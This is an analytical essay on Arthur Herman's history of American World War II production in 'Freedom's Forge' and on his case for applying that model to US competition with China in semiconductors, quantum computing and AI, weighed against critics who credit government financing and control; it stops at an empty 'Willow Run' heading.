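# Arthur Herman's "Freedom's Forge" analogy: American war production as a model for competing with China in AI

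## Arthur Herman and his account of American war production

During World War II, American factories and shipyards armed the United States and supplied much of what its allies fought with. President Franklin Roosevelt called this role the "arsenal of democracy" in a December 1940 broadcast. People have argued ever since about who deserves the credit, and Arthur Herman, an American historian, gives most of it to business. In *Freedom's Forge* (2012), he argued that private companies produced weapons so fast because Washington set the goal, paid the bills and mostly let the companies decide what to make and how. Since at least 2019, he has argued that the United States should compete with China in artificial intelligence, semiconductors and quantum computing the same way, an argument that depends a good deal on whether his account of the war is right.

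Herman has a doctorate from Johns Hopkins and made his name with popular histories, including *How the Scots Invented the Modern World* and *Gandhi and Churchill*, a Pulitzer finalist. When *Freedom's Forge* came out, he was a resident scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, according to Fred Andrews's New York Times review of the book. He joined another Washington think tank, the Hudson Institute, in 2014, according to a biography from the consultancy American Global Strategies, and founded and directed its Quantum Alliance Initiative, a program on quantum computing and cryptography. In 2020–21 he was senior adviser to Robert O'Brien, the National Security Advisor in the first Trump administration. Hudson Institute's *Arthur Herman* page now lists him as a former fellow, and Civitas Institute's *Arthur Herman* page lists him as a senior research fellow at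 that institute, which is part of the University of Texas at Austin. He also runs a technology consultancy called Freedom's Forge Solutions, according to the author's note in RP Mystic's *Arthur Herman*.

### From Dunkirk to Pearl Harbor

Herman (2025), in *How We Built the Arsenal of Democracy*, ranked the US Army of 1940 eighteenth in the world, just behind the Dutch. Herman (2026), in *The Private Sector Goes to War*, an article for the Coolidge Review, ranked it nineteenth, smaller than the armies of Portugal and Hungary. The army was tiny by either ranking, and in May 1940 German tanks were crossing France. George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, told Roosevelt that five German divisions landing on the American coast could go anywhere they wished.

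On May 23 Roosevelt called Bernard Baruch, the financier who had rescued American war production in World War I, and asked him to do it again. Baruch, who was sixty-nine, declined. In the book's version, retold in the United States Studies Centre's review *Freedom's Forge*, Roosevelt then asked for the three best production men in the country, and Baruch named William "Bill" Knudsen three times. Knudsen was a Danish immigrant who had worked his way up from the shop floor, organized production for Henry Ford and become president of General Motors. He met Roosevelt on May 30 and took the job for a dollar a year.

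Knudsen asked for broad authority and eighteen months. He needed the time because factories could not build tanks or aircraft engines without new machine tools (the lathes, presses and milling machines that shape metal parts), and most of those tools had not been built yet. He was right about the bottleneck. *The Production Record*, by the official historians of the Army Air Forces, reports that nearly every major aircraft manufacturer blamed a shortage of machine tools for its troubles at some point between 1940 and 1943. Knudsen also wanted companies to add military orders to their civilian ones at first. International Harvester, for example, could start making machine gun parts while still building tractors, and its workers would know the job by the time war came.

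The New Dealers, the officials behind Roosevelt's economic programs of the 1930s, disliked nearly all of this. They did not want corporate executives running rearmament, and some hoped to use it to finish the New Deal by turning the economy into one centrally managed enterprise. They pressed for a production czar with sweeping powers. In *How American Business Saved Civilization*, an interview with the magazine Chief Executive, Herman gave two reasons why Roosevelt sided with Knudsen anyway. The first was that Harry Hopkins, the president's closest adviser, had come to think that pushing reform would fail and that only Knudsen could get results quickly. The second was that a czar would have been a rival to Roosevelt, while Knudsen had little formal power and did not seem to want any.

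Herman writes that American war production was approaching Germany's by the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, eighteen months after June 1940. For aircraft he could have made a stronger claim, since American plants delivered 19,433 military planes in 1941 and German plants 11,776. Almost half of the American planes were trainers, though, so the totals overstate the American advantage. Once the country was at war, Knudsen's critics got their way. Roosevelt put Donald Nelson, a former Sears, Roebuck executive, in charge of the new War Production Board, and Knudsen learned from a radio newscast that he had lost his job. According to Herman, Nelson reviewed what he had inherited and kept it going.

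### Three principles

Herman reduces Knudsen's method to three principles, each of which met a practical difficulty.

Knudsen first went to the most productive companies, whether or not they had ever made a weapon. The country had almost no arms industry to expand, and he reasoned that firms with large engineering departments could learn to make weapons. General Electric had to work out how to make ten thousand bazookas in thirty days. When Knudsen asked the head of Chrysler to build tanks, the man replied that he had never seen one, but that if Knudsen told him what a tank was, he would say whether he could build it.

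The aircraft record partly supports this principle. Eleven established aircraft makers delivered more than 70 percent of the military planes, while Ford, Goodyear and a division of General Motors together built about 8 percent. Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, one of Herman's favorite examples, started later than most and needed more help from the aircraft industry than Ford had expected. But in 1944 it produced more aircraft by weight than any other plant in the country. Engine production supports Herman's case much better. Car companies, working under license from the engine makers Wright and Pratt & Whitney, built roughly 43 percent of the aircraft engines the services accepted.

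The second principle was to judge results and stop worrying about process. Army purchasing rules in 1940 were slow and complicated, and a company answering a request for proposals had to pay for its own prototype. According to Herman, the Army sent out 186 such requests that summer and two companies responded. Knudsen's remedy was for the government to advance funds so that firms could retool and hire, and to sign cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, under which it covered a firm's costs and paid an agreed fee on top.

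Suppose a company expects to spend $10 million making a gun it has never made before, for a fee of $600,000. If the work costs $13 million, the government pays $13.6 million and the company still earns its $600,000. Underestimating the cost of an unfamiliar product therefore cannot ruin the firm, and padding the bill does not raise its fee. The usual complaint about these contracts is that the firm also gains nothing by keeping costs down. The arrangement moved the financial risk from the company to the Treasury, which is a little at odds with a story about private enterprise.

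Third, Knudsen kept participation voluntary. Washington did not tell companies what to make or assign workers to plants, because Knudsen thought the companies knew better than any official what they could do well. Herman's example is the M1 carbine, a light rifle whose makers included Underwood Typewriter, IBM, National Postal Meter and Rock-Ola, a Chicago jukebox manufacturer. A planner would probably not have chosen these companies. Participation became less voluntary after Pearl Harbor, when deep cuts in civilian production left smaller firms "no choice", according to the official air historians.

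Herman does not always list the same principles. In the 2025 article, the second principle is broader and more political. Knudsen insisted that Roosevelt clear away tax rules and suspend antitrust laws as well as fix procurement. Before a House subcommittee, Herman named a different "third principle", that war production was a response to specific enemy weapons such as the U-boat and the Japanese Zero. These versions don't contradict one another, but they recommend different things, since a government could simplify its purchasing without changing antitrust law.

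### Pontiac, Saginaw and the claim about innovation

In *Testimony for the House Armed Services Subcommittee*, Herman gives two examples from General Motors. Pontiac, a car division, took on the 20-millimeter Oerlikon antiaircraft gun. Its engineers completely redesigned the gun and cut production time from three and a half hours to 15 minutes. Saginaw Steering Gear had never made a firearm. It had a contract for 280 Browning machine guns by March 1942 and delivered 28,000.

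Herman chose these examples because they were successes. His source for the Pontiac figure is a 1950 history of the Automotive Council for War Production, the car industry's wartime body, which had good reason to emphasize its best work. The hundredfold gap at Saginaw may also be partly due to a very cautious order.

Herman infers from them that "innovation follows productivity, not the other way around". People learn how to improve a thing by making it repeatedly, so the firms that make the most will tend to improve the most. A government that wants better weapons should therefore give its orders to the best producers and expect the ideas to follow. The claim that people learn by making has good support outside the car industry too. Boeing's Seattle plant needed 35,400 man-hours to build a B-17 bomber in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later. Republic Aviation, on Long Island, cut the man-hours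 for a P-47 fighter from 22,200 to 9,100 over the same twelve months.

But in all of these cases, people were getting better at building a weapon that already existed. High-volume production could get in the way of inventing a new one. An assembly line depends on a settled design, while air crews in different theaters kept asking for more armor, longer range and newer radios. Until 1944 the Army Air Forces could not put all these changes into the assembly lines without unacceptable delays. The factories kept building standard models, and separate modification centers, which employed more than 45,000 workers at their peak, altered the planes afterwards. Herman's own examples also link new capabilities to enemy threats. He credits the threat from Axis fighters for the decision to put a British Rolls-Royce engine in the P-51 Mustang, and the fear of a German bomb for the atomic bomb. The Pontiac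 story is therefore good evidence that manufacturers learn by manufacturing, but rather weak evidence about where new technologies come from.

### Counting the planes

The official air historians count 299,293 military aircraft produced between July 1940 and August 1945. These cost almost $45 billion, out of $183 billion for all American munitions. The historians' yearly figures show a steep rise in production.

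| Year | United States | Britain | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | 15,049 | 10,826 | 4,768 |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 20,094 | 11,776 | 5,088 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 23,672 | 15,556 | 8,861 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 26,263 | 25,527 | 16,693 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 26,461 | 39,807 | 28,180 |

The gap was even wider by weight because the United States built so many heavy bombers. It produced 1.1 billion pounds of airframes in 1944, while Germany produced about 175 million. For other equipment, the totals Herman gave in 2026 include 86,000 tanks, 2.5 million trucks and 5,600 merchant ships.

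His aircraft totals vary. He gives 286,000 "warplanes" in the Coolidge Review and in the Chief Executive interview, 324,000 "aircraft" in the 2025 article, and 342,000 elsewhere. Different definitions may explain some of this. The official total leaves out 14,614 civilian planes built from 1940 to 1942 and 15,793 gliders. Adding the civilian planes brings it to about 314,000, and adding the gliders as well brings it to about 330,000, so 324,000 is a believable figure for aircraft of every kind. The 286,000 figure is harder to explain. It is too high for combat planes alone, which numbered about 202,000. Subtracting the 13,643 light communications planes from the official total leaves almost exactly 286,000, but that could be a coincidence, and Herman does not say what he is counting. The 342,000 figure is higher than any of these counts and looks like 324,000 with two digits swapped.

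Official totals also differ a little. Army Air Forces statisticians counted 299,230 in *Aircraft and Equipment*, which looks like the same number but covers six more months and has no category for target drones. These discrepancies don't affect Herman's main point, since the United States far outbuilt everyone else on any count, but they are a reason to check his numbers before repeating them. The 2025 article also puts American merchant ship launches at 50 a day in 1944, a pace at which the yards would have finished the whole war's 5,600 in under four months.

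### How reviewers took it

Most reviewers in 2012 enjoyed the book, but several were wary of its politics. The Economist named it one of the best books of the year. Kirkus Reviews' *Freedom's Forge*, a starred review, called it a "magnificent, controversial re-examination" of what business did in the war. Publishers Weekly's *Freedom's Forge* (2012) described it as compulsively readable but at times "not-so-subtle hagiography" of American capitalists. Andrews called Herman "avowedly pro-business" and told readers they could enjoy the story without sharing his view. A line from the book, quoted in Ribbonfarm's *Notes -- Freedom's Forge by Arthur Herman* (2020), illustrates that view: the heroes' "foes weren't German or Japanese soldiers but Washington politicians and bureaucrats".

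Christopher Rein's review of *Freedom's Forge* in the journal War, Literature & the Arts was much harsher (Rein, 2012). He wrote that the American Enterprise Institute had commissioned and paid for the book, and that Herman had replaced the real collaboration of government, business and labor with an "alternate reality" in which business won alone. His counterexample was Henry Kaiser, the dam builder turned shipbuilder whom the book features alongside Knudsen. Rein pointed out that Kaiser's shipyards depended entirely on government contracts and that the business collapsed soon after the war. The contracts are less of a problem for Herman than Rein suggests, because Herman's own account says the government paid. The charge that Herman portrays officials and unions mainly as obstacles is harder to answer, and friendlier readers noticed this too. John Culclasure, a retired Air Force colonel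 who reviewed the book for Strategic Studies Quarterly, called it a page-turner but warned admirers of Roosevelt's New Deal what to expect.

The book has since found a second audience among people who want to apply its lessons. In Noahpinion's *Book Review*, an economics writer working out how the United States should prepare its economy for conflict said he liked it best of the books on war mobilization he had read so far. Dominic Cummings wrote in *People, ideas, machines X* that the people running DOGE, the second Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, had its lessons in mind.

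## The wartime model applied to chips, quantum computing and AI

Seven years after *Freedom's Forge*, Herman's *America Needs an Industrial Policy* (2019) turned the book's history into a program for competing with China. Industrial policy, meaning government action to shift an economy toward chosen industries, was an odd thing for a conservative historian to advocate. Herman admitted that the phrase reminded many Americans of Soviet five-year plans and Solyndra, a solar company that failed after Washington backed it. But he thought leaving technology to the market had failed as well. For four decades, he wrote, Americans had assumed that private capital would go where the country most needed it and Silicon Valley would look after the national interest. Meanwhile, China had picked ten industries to dominate under a plan called Made in China 2025. By his account, American companies were helping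 China, including Google, which had built a major AI center there while refusing to support certain Pentagon programs.

Herman offered the Freedom's Forge model, in which the government sets goals and provides money but private companies do the production, as an alternative to choosing between markets and planners. He wanted to apply it only to the handful of industries that would decide the balance of power, and he wrote that nobody was seriously proposing anything on the scale of the wartime mobilization. The idea already had admirers who otherwise agreed on little. Herman reported that Peter Navarro, an economic adviser to President Trump, spoke highly of the book, and that aides to the left-wing congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had promoted it as a model for their Green New Deal. Both camps may like the model partly because it leaves open how much the government should do.

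### Six principles

Herman's first principle is to define the threat. In the summer of 1940 the goal was to keep Britain fighting, and officials could judge their decisions against it. He thinks a policy aimed at competition from China will be more coherent than one meant to create jobs. That is probably right, though competing with China is a much vaguer goal than keeping Britain in the war.

Second, people from industry should plan the strategy, as Knudsen did. Herman cares less about which tools a government uses than about whether they form a strategy. He accepts tools including tax incentives, tariffs, joint boards of officials and executives, pooled intellectual property, seed money for start-ups and government investment in factories. The last has a wartime precedent in the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency that financed war plants.

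Third, the effort should bring in companies from outside the sector, as wartime shipbuilding did with Henry Kaiser's. For 5G wireless networks, Herman's example in 2019, this would have meant inviting strong manufacturers to join telecom companies and their usual suppliers. There is also a political reason to include outsiders, since industrial policy tends to make the biggest companies bigger and newcomers make that harder.

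The fourth principle is "oversight, not oversteering". Wartime officials set production targets, controlled prices and allocated scarce materials, but Herman says they learned to stay out of the production process itself. This is a broad definition of oversight, since an official who decides which plants get aluminum partly decides what the country makes.

His example of oversight is the Truman Committee, which the Senate set up in 1941 under Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, to investigate war contractors. Its members held hundreds of hearings, traveled thousands of miles to inspect sites and saved millions of dollars in cost overruns. Contractors dreaded their visits because fraud could mean jail. The committee is essential to Herman's account because the government used cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts and had suspended antitrust law, so someone outside the companies had to monitor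 spending. He credits this balance of freedom and accountability with preventing regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the officials meant to supervise them.

Fifth, the government should plan its exit. By the spring of 1944, more than a year before victory in Europe, officials were working out how to return factories to civilian production, and trade magazines devoted issues to winding up war contracts. Private investment rose from $10.6 billion in 1945 to $30.6 billion in 1946. Herman wants any industrial policy to end once it has met its goals or clearly won't meet them. However, competition with China may never have a clear endpoint like the surrender that ended the war.

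The last principle is to find a leader who embodies the effort, as Roosevelt and Knudsen did. Herman says the model would require presidential leadership today, along with a comprehensive strategy, coordination with allies and a commitment to reform the status quo, but he does not ask for a new Truman Committee.

That is a significant omission, because he regards capture as the greatest danger in today's Washington. He answers that capture already exists, and that the lack of a strategic vision causes it more than government intervention does. This answer is rather weak, because a government with more money to hand out gives companies more reason to lobby for it, whatever its vision. The wartime answer to that problem was an investigating committee with the power to embarrass people.

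### Public money for chips and quantum computing

Herman went furthest in supporting public spending when he wrote about semiconductors. In 2019 he wrote that China's chip industry was about one-ninth the size of America's but that Beijing was spending more than $30 billion to expand it. He returned to the subject in a Forbes column, *China's Push For Digital Sovereignty Demands A U.S. Response*, while Congress was considering the CHIPS for America Act. He wrote that the American share of world chip production had fallen from more than a third in 1990 to 12 percent. A new chip factory could cost $7.5 billion, he added, more than even the largest American chip companies could afford, and their foreign competitors all had government help. "We are going to have to do the same", he concluded. He backed a proposal from the Boston Consulting Group and the chip industry's trade association for a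 $50 billion federal investment in up to 19 new factories. He also backed a strict embargo on selling chipmaking equipment to China.

His precedent this time was SEMATECH, a public-private partnership from the 1980s. Fourteen American chip companies pooled intellectual property, with federal support, to solve manufacturing problems and win back customers from Japanese firms. By 1996 it had stopped taking government money. SEMATECH is probably a better model for Herman's purposes than the war itself, because it operated in peacetime, had a specific competitor, left the companies in charge and didn't depend on federal money indefinitely.

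Congress gave Herman roughly what he had asked for. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion in manufacturing incentives and $11 billion for research and development, according to a Carnegie Endowment table. According to the Belfer Center, Trump called the act a "horrible, horrible thing" in an address to Congress in March 2025, while celebrating a promise by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to invest another $100 billion in Arizona.

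His administration then went further into industrial policy than the act had. On August 22, 2025, the government became the largest single shareholder in the chipmaker Intel. According to Tierney (2025), in *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, the investment was worth $8.9 billion, the government agreed to vote its shares as Intel's management directs, and grants that had carried conditions became unconditional, permanent capital. Similar stakes in mining companies followed. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* puts the total committed to such stakes at $10 billion, most of it for Intel. Lincicome (2026), in *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, objects to the approach as an affront to free enterprise and describes the growing set of stakes as a risky portfolio.

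The Intel deal only partly follows Herman's own principles. The government paid and left the managers alone, as Knudsen would have wanted. But it gave up an independent vote and the conditions on its money, which left it few ways to hold the company to account. It put most of the money into one of the sector's largest companies, and permanent capital is hard to reconcile with an exit plan. Herman's Coolidge Review article, published the following summer, restates the wartime case but does not mention the stake.

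Quantum computers use the physics of subatomic particles to process data, and a large enough one could break much of the encryption now in use. Herman considered this possibly the most important technology race. In 2019 he contrasted a $10 billion Chinese quantum facility, begun in 2017, with the $1.25 billion over five years in the American National Quantum Initiative Act. An author biography at the library service Hoopla credits him with shaping that law.

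Washington now spends more on quantum technology. According to Infleqtion, a quantum company with an interest in the subject, the Commerce Department distributed more than $2 billion of CHIPS Act money to nine American quantum firms in May 2026, which is more than the 2018 law promised for five years of research. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act* (2026), a bill from April of that year, would renew the law. China may still be spending much more. New Kerala's *US Quantum Leadership at Risk as China Accelerates R&D Spending* quotes a claim from a congressional hearing that China invested over four times as much as the United States in quantum research and development in 2024. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, nevertheless judges that America leads in most quantum research, while China benefits from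 industrial-scale funding and central coordination.

The wartime comparison is more useful for quantum computing than the spending totals suggest. *Quantum's Industrial Moment* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns of gaps in American manufacturing capacity and of dependence on foreign suppliers, including China. Knudsen faced the same sort of problem in 1940, when machine tools were in short supply. Public money for components might therefore do more good than another prize for the fastest computer.

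Herman also wants to restrict the quantum technology China can buy, though less broadly than chips. In *Can the US Halt China's Quantum Quest?*, a column from the time of the Biden administration's October 2022 chip controls, he agreed with critics that a heavy-handed quantum embargo could damage research in a young field. He proposed controls on specific items, such as quantum chips and military sensors, and wanted small and mid-sized firms to advise on them along with IBM and Microsoft.

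### Government as broker

On December 6, 2023, Herman presented the model to a House Armed Services subcommittee at a hearing on what lessons to draw today from past military innovation. The committee's *Back to the Future* (2024) is the official transcript.

Herman told the subcommittee that government should act as a broker between industry and the armed forces. Usually, the Defense Department decides what it needs, contracts with companies for it and delivers the product. Herman would have officials start by asking companies what they already have. If the armed forces like something, they set the time frame, and the company explains how it will meet their production needs. The armed forces' experience with the product then shapes the next version. This approach suits frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, fairly well, because private companies built these models without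 waiting for a military order. It helps less when no company has a product to offer. Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, whose district is in Silicon Valley, reminded those at the hearing that GPS and the internet had come out of Defense Department research.

Herman also urged the members to plan from a threat instead of a technology. He complained that discussion of AI and quantum computing dwelt on what the technologies could do and neglected the enemy they were supposed to counter. His example was the Army's "Big Five" weapons of the 1970s, which included the Abrams tank and the Patriot missile. The Army developed each one for a specific Soviet threat in Europe. This advice somewhat conflicts with the broker idea, since a buyer who starts from the enemy may want something that no company is offering. Herman also does not follow the advice in his prepared testimony, because he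 does not name the Chinese weapon or operation that American AI ought to defeat.

Herman said people constantly asked him whether the United States could build the arsenal of democracy again, and he answered "yes—but not alone". During World War II nearly everything the factories needed came from the forty-eight states, whereas today's supply chains run around the world and many end in China. He therefore proposed an "Arsenal of Democracies", a defense industrial network with Britain, other NATO members, Japan, South Korea and other trusted allies. Washington would ask these countries to let their technology companies develop weapons jointly with American ones, instead of pressing them for another quarter of a percent on their defense budgets.

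The economic case for this is good. Herman calculated that the democracies among the ten largest economies together produce more than twice China's GDP. He also cited a magazine ranking of technologically advanced countries, in which democracies took 18 of the top 20 places and China came 32nd. Such a ranking is weak evidence of who would win a technology race, and Herman himself had been warning for years that China was winning one. *The US Has a Game Changer in the Struggle for High-Tech Supremacy*, which he later wrote with the Republican congressman Michael McCaul, cites an Australian finding that China was ahead in 19 of 23 technologies covered by AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. McCaul and Herman wanted the three countries to share work on AI, quantum sensors and undersea drones, and blamed Washington for much of the delay. Congress had exempted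 the two allies from export licensing, but the Biden administration then excluded so many technologies that little of the exemption remained.

Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman, named *Freedom's Forge* as one of his favorite books but doubted that its story could be repeated, because a quick Chinese invasion of Taiwan might leave no time to turn car factories into bomber factories. He added that the industrial base had changed and that many weapons now depended on a single supplier that could fail. The timing objection is serious, since Knudsen had eighteen months and a large car industry to convert. Herman's answer is to start before a war begins. In *America Can’t Build for War Anymore*, Herman (2026) gives the United States three or four years to repair its defense industrial base or lose its standing as a superpower.

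### Coaxing and coercion

Herman contrasts the American and Chinese systems most fully in a 2024 article for Commentary, also available from the Hudson Institute. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China makes civilian technology and research available to its armed forces. Universities run joint laboratories with the military, and the army uses image-processing products from Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras. Herman also asserts that anything a private Chinese company develops in AI automatically belongs to the army, but his examples show only close cooperation and military purchasing.

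The American government has no such access. American AI companies "have to be coaxed, not coerced" into military work, Herman writes, and they can refuse. Google pulled out of a Pentagon project after its employees objected. He also complains that American AI is dispersed among more than 67,000 companies chasing market share, while China's effort is centralized and serves a single agenda. Three years earlier he had counted just over 2,000 active American AI firms, so the two counts must be based on very different definitions of an AI firm. He proposes a national AI strategy but does not describe it in any detail.

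This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his work. In a 2023 article for Tablet, he had praised the same dispersal as an American strength, and in his history of the war, the freedom to refuse was one reason mobilization worked. Herman could reply that dispersed firms are an advantage only when they share a goal, and that Roosevelt and Knudsen supplied one in 1940. Knudsen called this keeping "all noses pointed in the same direction". That reply is reasonable, but it implies that voluntary effort needs either an emergency or a very large customer. Roosevelt had both by 1942. An AI company with plenty of commercial business has much less reason to care what the Pentagon wants.

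Herman had already come close to admitting that a centrally planned economy could apply the wartime lesson. In a 2021 National Review article that the Hudson Institute also carries, he wrote that China had discovered how America won World War II, by investing in military technologies that set off a wider economic revolution. He admired China's clear blueprint and targeted funds, and regretted that American spending depended on the budget cycle and on who controlled Congress. If Beijing can apply the lesson through state direction, it is mostly about money and purpose, and the private enterprise in *Freedom's Forge* matters less than Herman usually says.

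China's AI spending is also unclear from his articles. In 2019 he described a national goal of spending $150 billion to lead the world in AI by 2030. He gave the same figure in 2021 as the total investment under China's AI plan, and in 2024 as government money that President Xi Jinping had set aside. These would be different commitments, and Herman gives no American total to compare with any of them. China had not taken the lead by late 2026. The strongest public models were American, and the best models that anyone could download were Chinese and some months behind.

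### Knudsen's successors

In his 2025 National Review article, Herman named people who could play Knudsen's part: Elon Musk, the heads of the defense technology companies Palantir and Anduril, and leaders of the largest technology firms, including Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. He wrote that "they will answer" if the president calls on them as Roosevelt called on Knudsen. He expected less from Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which he thought were too tied to the Pentagon's bureaucracy. Companies with little or no commercial business accounted for 6 percent of major defense programs at the end of the Cold War and 61 percent in 2024, and he wanted to reverse those numbers.

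Herman proposed six steps. The government should first remove regulations that slow defense production, starting with the Pentagon's budget rules. Manufacturers should use AI, robotics and 3-D printing to make several products in one plant, perhaps with one line of sensors for the military and another for commercial buyers. Small specialized suppliers should get more of the work. They should also take on apprentices, because only about 0.3 percent of working-age Americans are in registered apprenticeships, while Germany's rate is seven times higher. Universities should return to defense research, including AI and quantum computing. Finally, the government should encourage venture capitalists to invest in defense. In most of the plan, AI is a tool for making weapons faster, and little of it concerns who builds the best models.

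Herman's 2019 essay allowed tariffs, joint boards and public investment in plants, while his newer articles put more weight on reducing government interference. In the Wall Street Journal's *The World War II Lesson for DOGE*, he compared Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy, the first leaders of Trump's cost-cutting drive, to the dollar-a-year men who ran war production. He complained that Washington had spent more than a century restraining private energy. His 2026 account of the war likewise credits the removal of "unnecessary regulations".

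Herman has kept some of the older program. He welcomed the billions for ships and munitions in Trump's 2025 budget law, and in a July 2025 article for RealClearWire he still recommended that companies share facilities and ideas, as carmakers did during the war. He now imagined them doing this on industrial campuses, where tenants would get cheaper capital and common services. His emphasis has changed more than his principles, but the financing does differ. Under the sixth step of 2025, venture capitalists would carry more of the risk that the Treasury took on in 1940, and they can decline a project that the country needs if it would be unprofitable.

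Herman (2026), in *Founder's Fire*, extends the argument from wartime industry to all of American history. He argues that founders in politics and business have repeatedly remade the country, with examples from Eli Whitney's cotton gin to the companies now building AI. *America's Vision Statement*, Henry Olsen's review in the Washington Free Beacon, draws from the book the conclusion that the country should now back Trump's political revolution and Trump should back the AI revolution. Herman presents AI chiefly as a race with China. He also defends the tariffs under which earlier entrepreneurs thrived, so even now he does not want government to withdraw altogether.

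Olsen liked the book but noticed that Franklin Roosevelt is almost missing from it. Roosevelt won much of his support by promising to curb the power of businessmen, and Olsen thinks politicians would be foolish to ignore public worries about AI and jobs. In 2019, Herman had given Roosevelt half the credit for the arsenal of democracy, which makes the omission stranger. Knudsen does not fit the new book very well either, because Herman blames salaried managers for the decline of American industry after 1950, and Knudsen had spent his career as one.

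## Did business or government produce the weapons?

Herman's advice for today depends on his account of the war, which other historians dispute. Mark Wilson of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte is one of the main critics. In *Destructive Creation*, Wilson (2016) called business and government "reluctant, contentious, and even bitter partners". In his account, Washington paid for most of the new war plants, owned many of them and regulated the companies closely. Business leaders resented this and gave the public a different account. In 1942 the National Association of Manufacturers ran a "Production for Victory" tour, and companies used radio advertisements to promote free enterprise. The notes to RUSI's podcast with Wilson, *Creating Destruction*, describe the story of businessmen "freed from the dead hand of government" as the prevailing myth.

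In July 2023, Wilson and Herman discussed what the United States could learn from the war as it armed Ukraine and tried to deter an invasion of Taiwan, on the Hudson Institute panel *Lessons from the World War II Arsenal of Democracy*. In their books, they agree that companies and the government both took part in war production, but disagree about which made the important decisions and took the risks.

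Duncan's review of *Destructive Creation* (2017) praised Wilson's research but found the evidence more mixed than his conclusions suggest. For instance, business leaders headed several mobilization agencies. Wilson emphasizes the many subcontractors, but large firms held most of the prime contracts, much as Knudsen had intended.

### Who paid for the factories

In 1940 hardly anyone in authority wanted the government to own factories. Jesse Jones, who ran the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal lending agency, predicted that private sources would supply most of the capital. Bossie and Mason (2020), in *The Public Role in Economic Transformation*, trace how that plan failed. They wrote for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, and like Herman they draw a lesson from the war, in their case that government should lead the response to pandemics and climate change.

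The government first tried a tax break that let a company write off an approved defense plant at 20 percent a year, instead of the usual 5 percent for buildings and 10 percent for equipment. Companies claimed it on $6.5 billion of facilities, but mostly on safe projects with a clear use after the war, which they would probably have built anyway. Next, the military offered to repay contractors for new plants in sixty monthly installments. Payments began only after the plant was complete, so the company and its bank still had to put up all the money first.

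The Defense Plant Corporation, which the RFC created in August 1940, solved the problem by owning the plants itself. The engine maker Wright Aeronautical, for example, needed more factory space to fill an order for 12,000 aircraft engines, and the RFC proposed a loan that Wright would pay off a little with each engine. The debt could cripple Wright if the orders stopped, and if they continued, Wright would repay the government with the government's own money and end up with a factory it had not paid for. So the corporation bought the factory, kept the title and leased it to Wright for a dollar a year. Wright ran the plant for a limited but fairly secure profit.

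The corporation eventually spent $7.8 billion, including just over $3 billion on aircraft, and owned about a third of the country's new wartime plant and equipment. Including what the armed services built, the federal government put about $20 billion into war industries, more than two-thirds of all the investment in them. Public money alone paid for 22 of the 25 largest plants, and private partners contributed only about 10 percent of the cost of the other three. Companies had money to invest, since private investment in the whole economy came to roughly $30 billion during the war, but they were reluctant to risk it on weapons plants that might be useless in peacetime.

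Public money also helped with Knudsen's machine tool shortage. The toolmakers were mostly small firms, and they were reluctant to expand mainly because they remembered how the military had abruptly canceled its contracts after World War I. The Defense Plant Corporation removed that risk by advancing them 30 percent of the price of standard tools before any customer had ordered them, and promising to pay the rest if no customer appeared. It placed almost $2 billion of these orders and had to put only $23 million worth of tools into storage, so the guarantee cost the government very little.

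Bossie and Mason find that the public share of investment was largest in the newest industries. Steel companies did most of their own investing. In aircraft, where output rose far above prewar levels, the government usually owned the plants. The government made essentially all the investment in uranium enrichment and synthetic rubber. Japan had captured 97 percent of America's rubber supply by early 1942, and the Defense Plant Corporation spent $700 million on 51 plants to replace it.

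Even for rubber, though, business and government share the credit. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, explains that scientists at the German company I.G. Farben had developed the government's chosen synthetic rubber in the late 1920s and licensed it to Standard Oil of New Jersey. Private companies had the chemistry and later ran the plants, but they had no reason to build a whole industry around a substitute while natural rubber was cheap.

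### Who decided what to make

After Pearl Harbor, the government also took control of materials. American Heritage's *The American Superweapon* (2025) describes how the War Production Board did this. The board had a branch for each industry that tracked what every plant could make, had already promised to make and had in stock. The branches passed this information up to divisions that compared orders, approved them and gave each a priority. A factory then received the order with authorization to draw on scarce materials. When there was too little aluminum for both the Army's bombers and the Navy's fighters, the board decided which service would wait. By the end of 1942, the board had more than 25,000 employees.

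American Heritage calls this a centrally planned economy. The term is a little strong, because companies still had private owners, signed contracts and made profits. But it describes 1943 better than the idea that firms chose what to make.

The government also controlled prices and profits. In the spring of 1942 the Office of Price Administration froze most prices at the highest level each seller had charged in March. Herman acknowledges the controls and reports a 20 percent burst of inflation when they ended, which suggests they had been holding prices down. A 1942 law required companies to renegotiate contracts that proved more profitable than expected. Congress also taxed excess profits, though Duncan writes that General Motors and Du Pont found loopholes that significantly reduced their tax bills.

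As a last resort, officials could seize a company. They sometimes did so to break a strike over wages, which helped the employer. They also took over firms that performed badly or refused to follow union membership rules. The seizures are therefore hard to describe as simply for or against business.

Herman's reply that officials stayed out of production itself is mostly right, though the seizures and the shipyards that the Navy owned and operated are exceptions. Even his critics Bossie and Mason write that private businesses carried out most military production, and that the private sector is comparatively good at production. They object to relying on it for financing. Herman's reply is therefore a good defense of private management, but it doesn't show that private enterprise could have built the arsenal without public capital.

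### Willow Run

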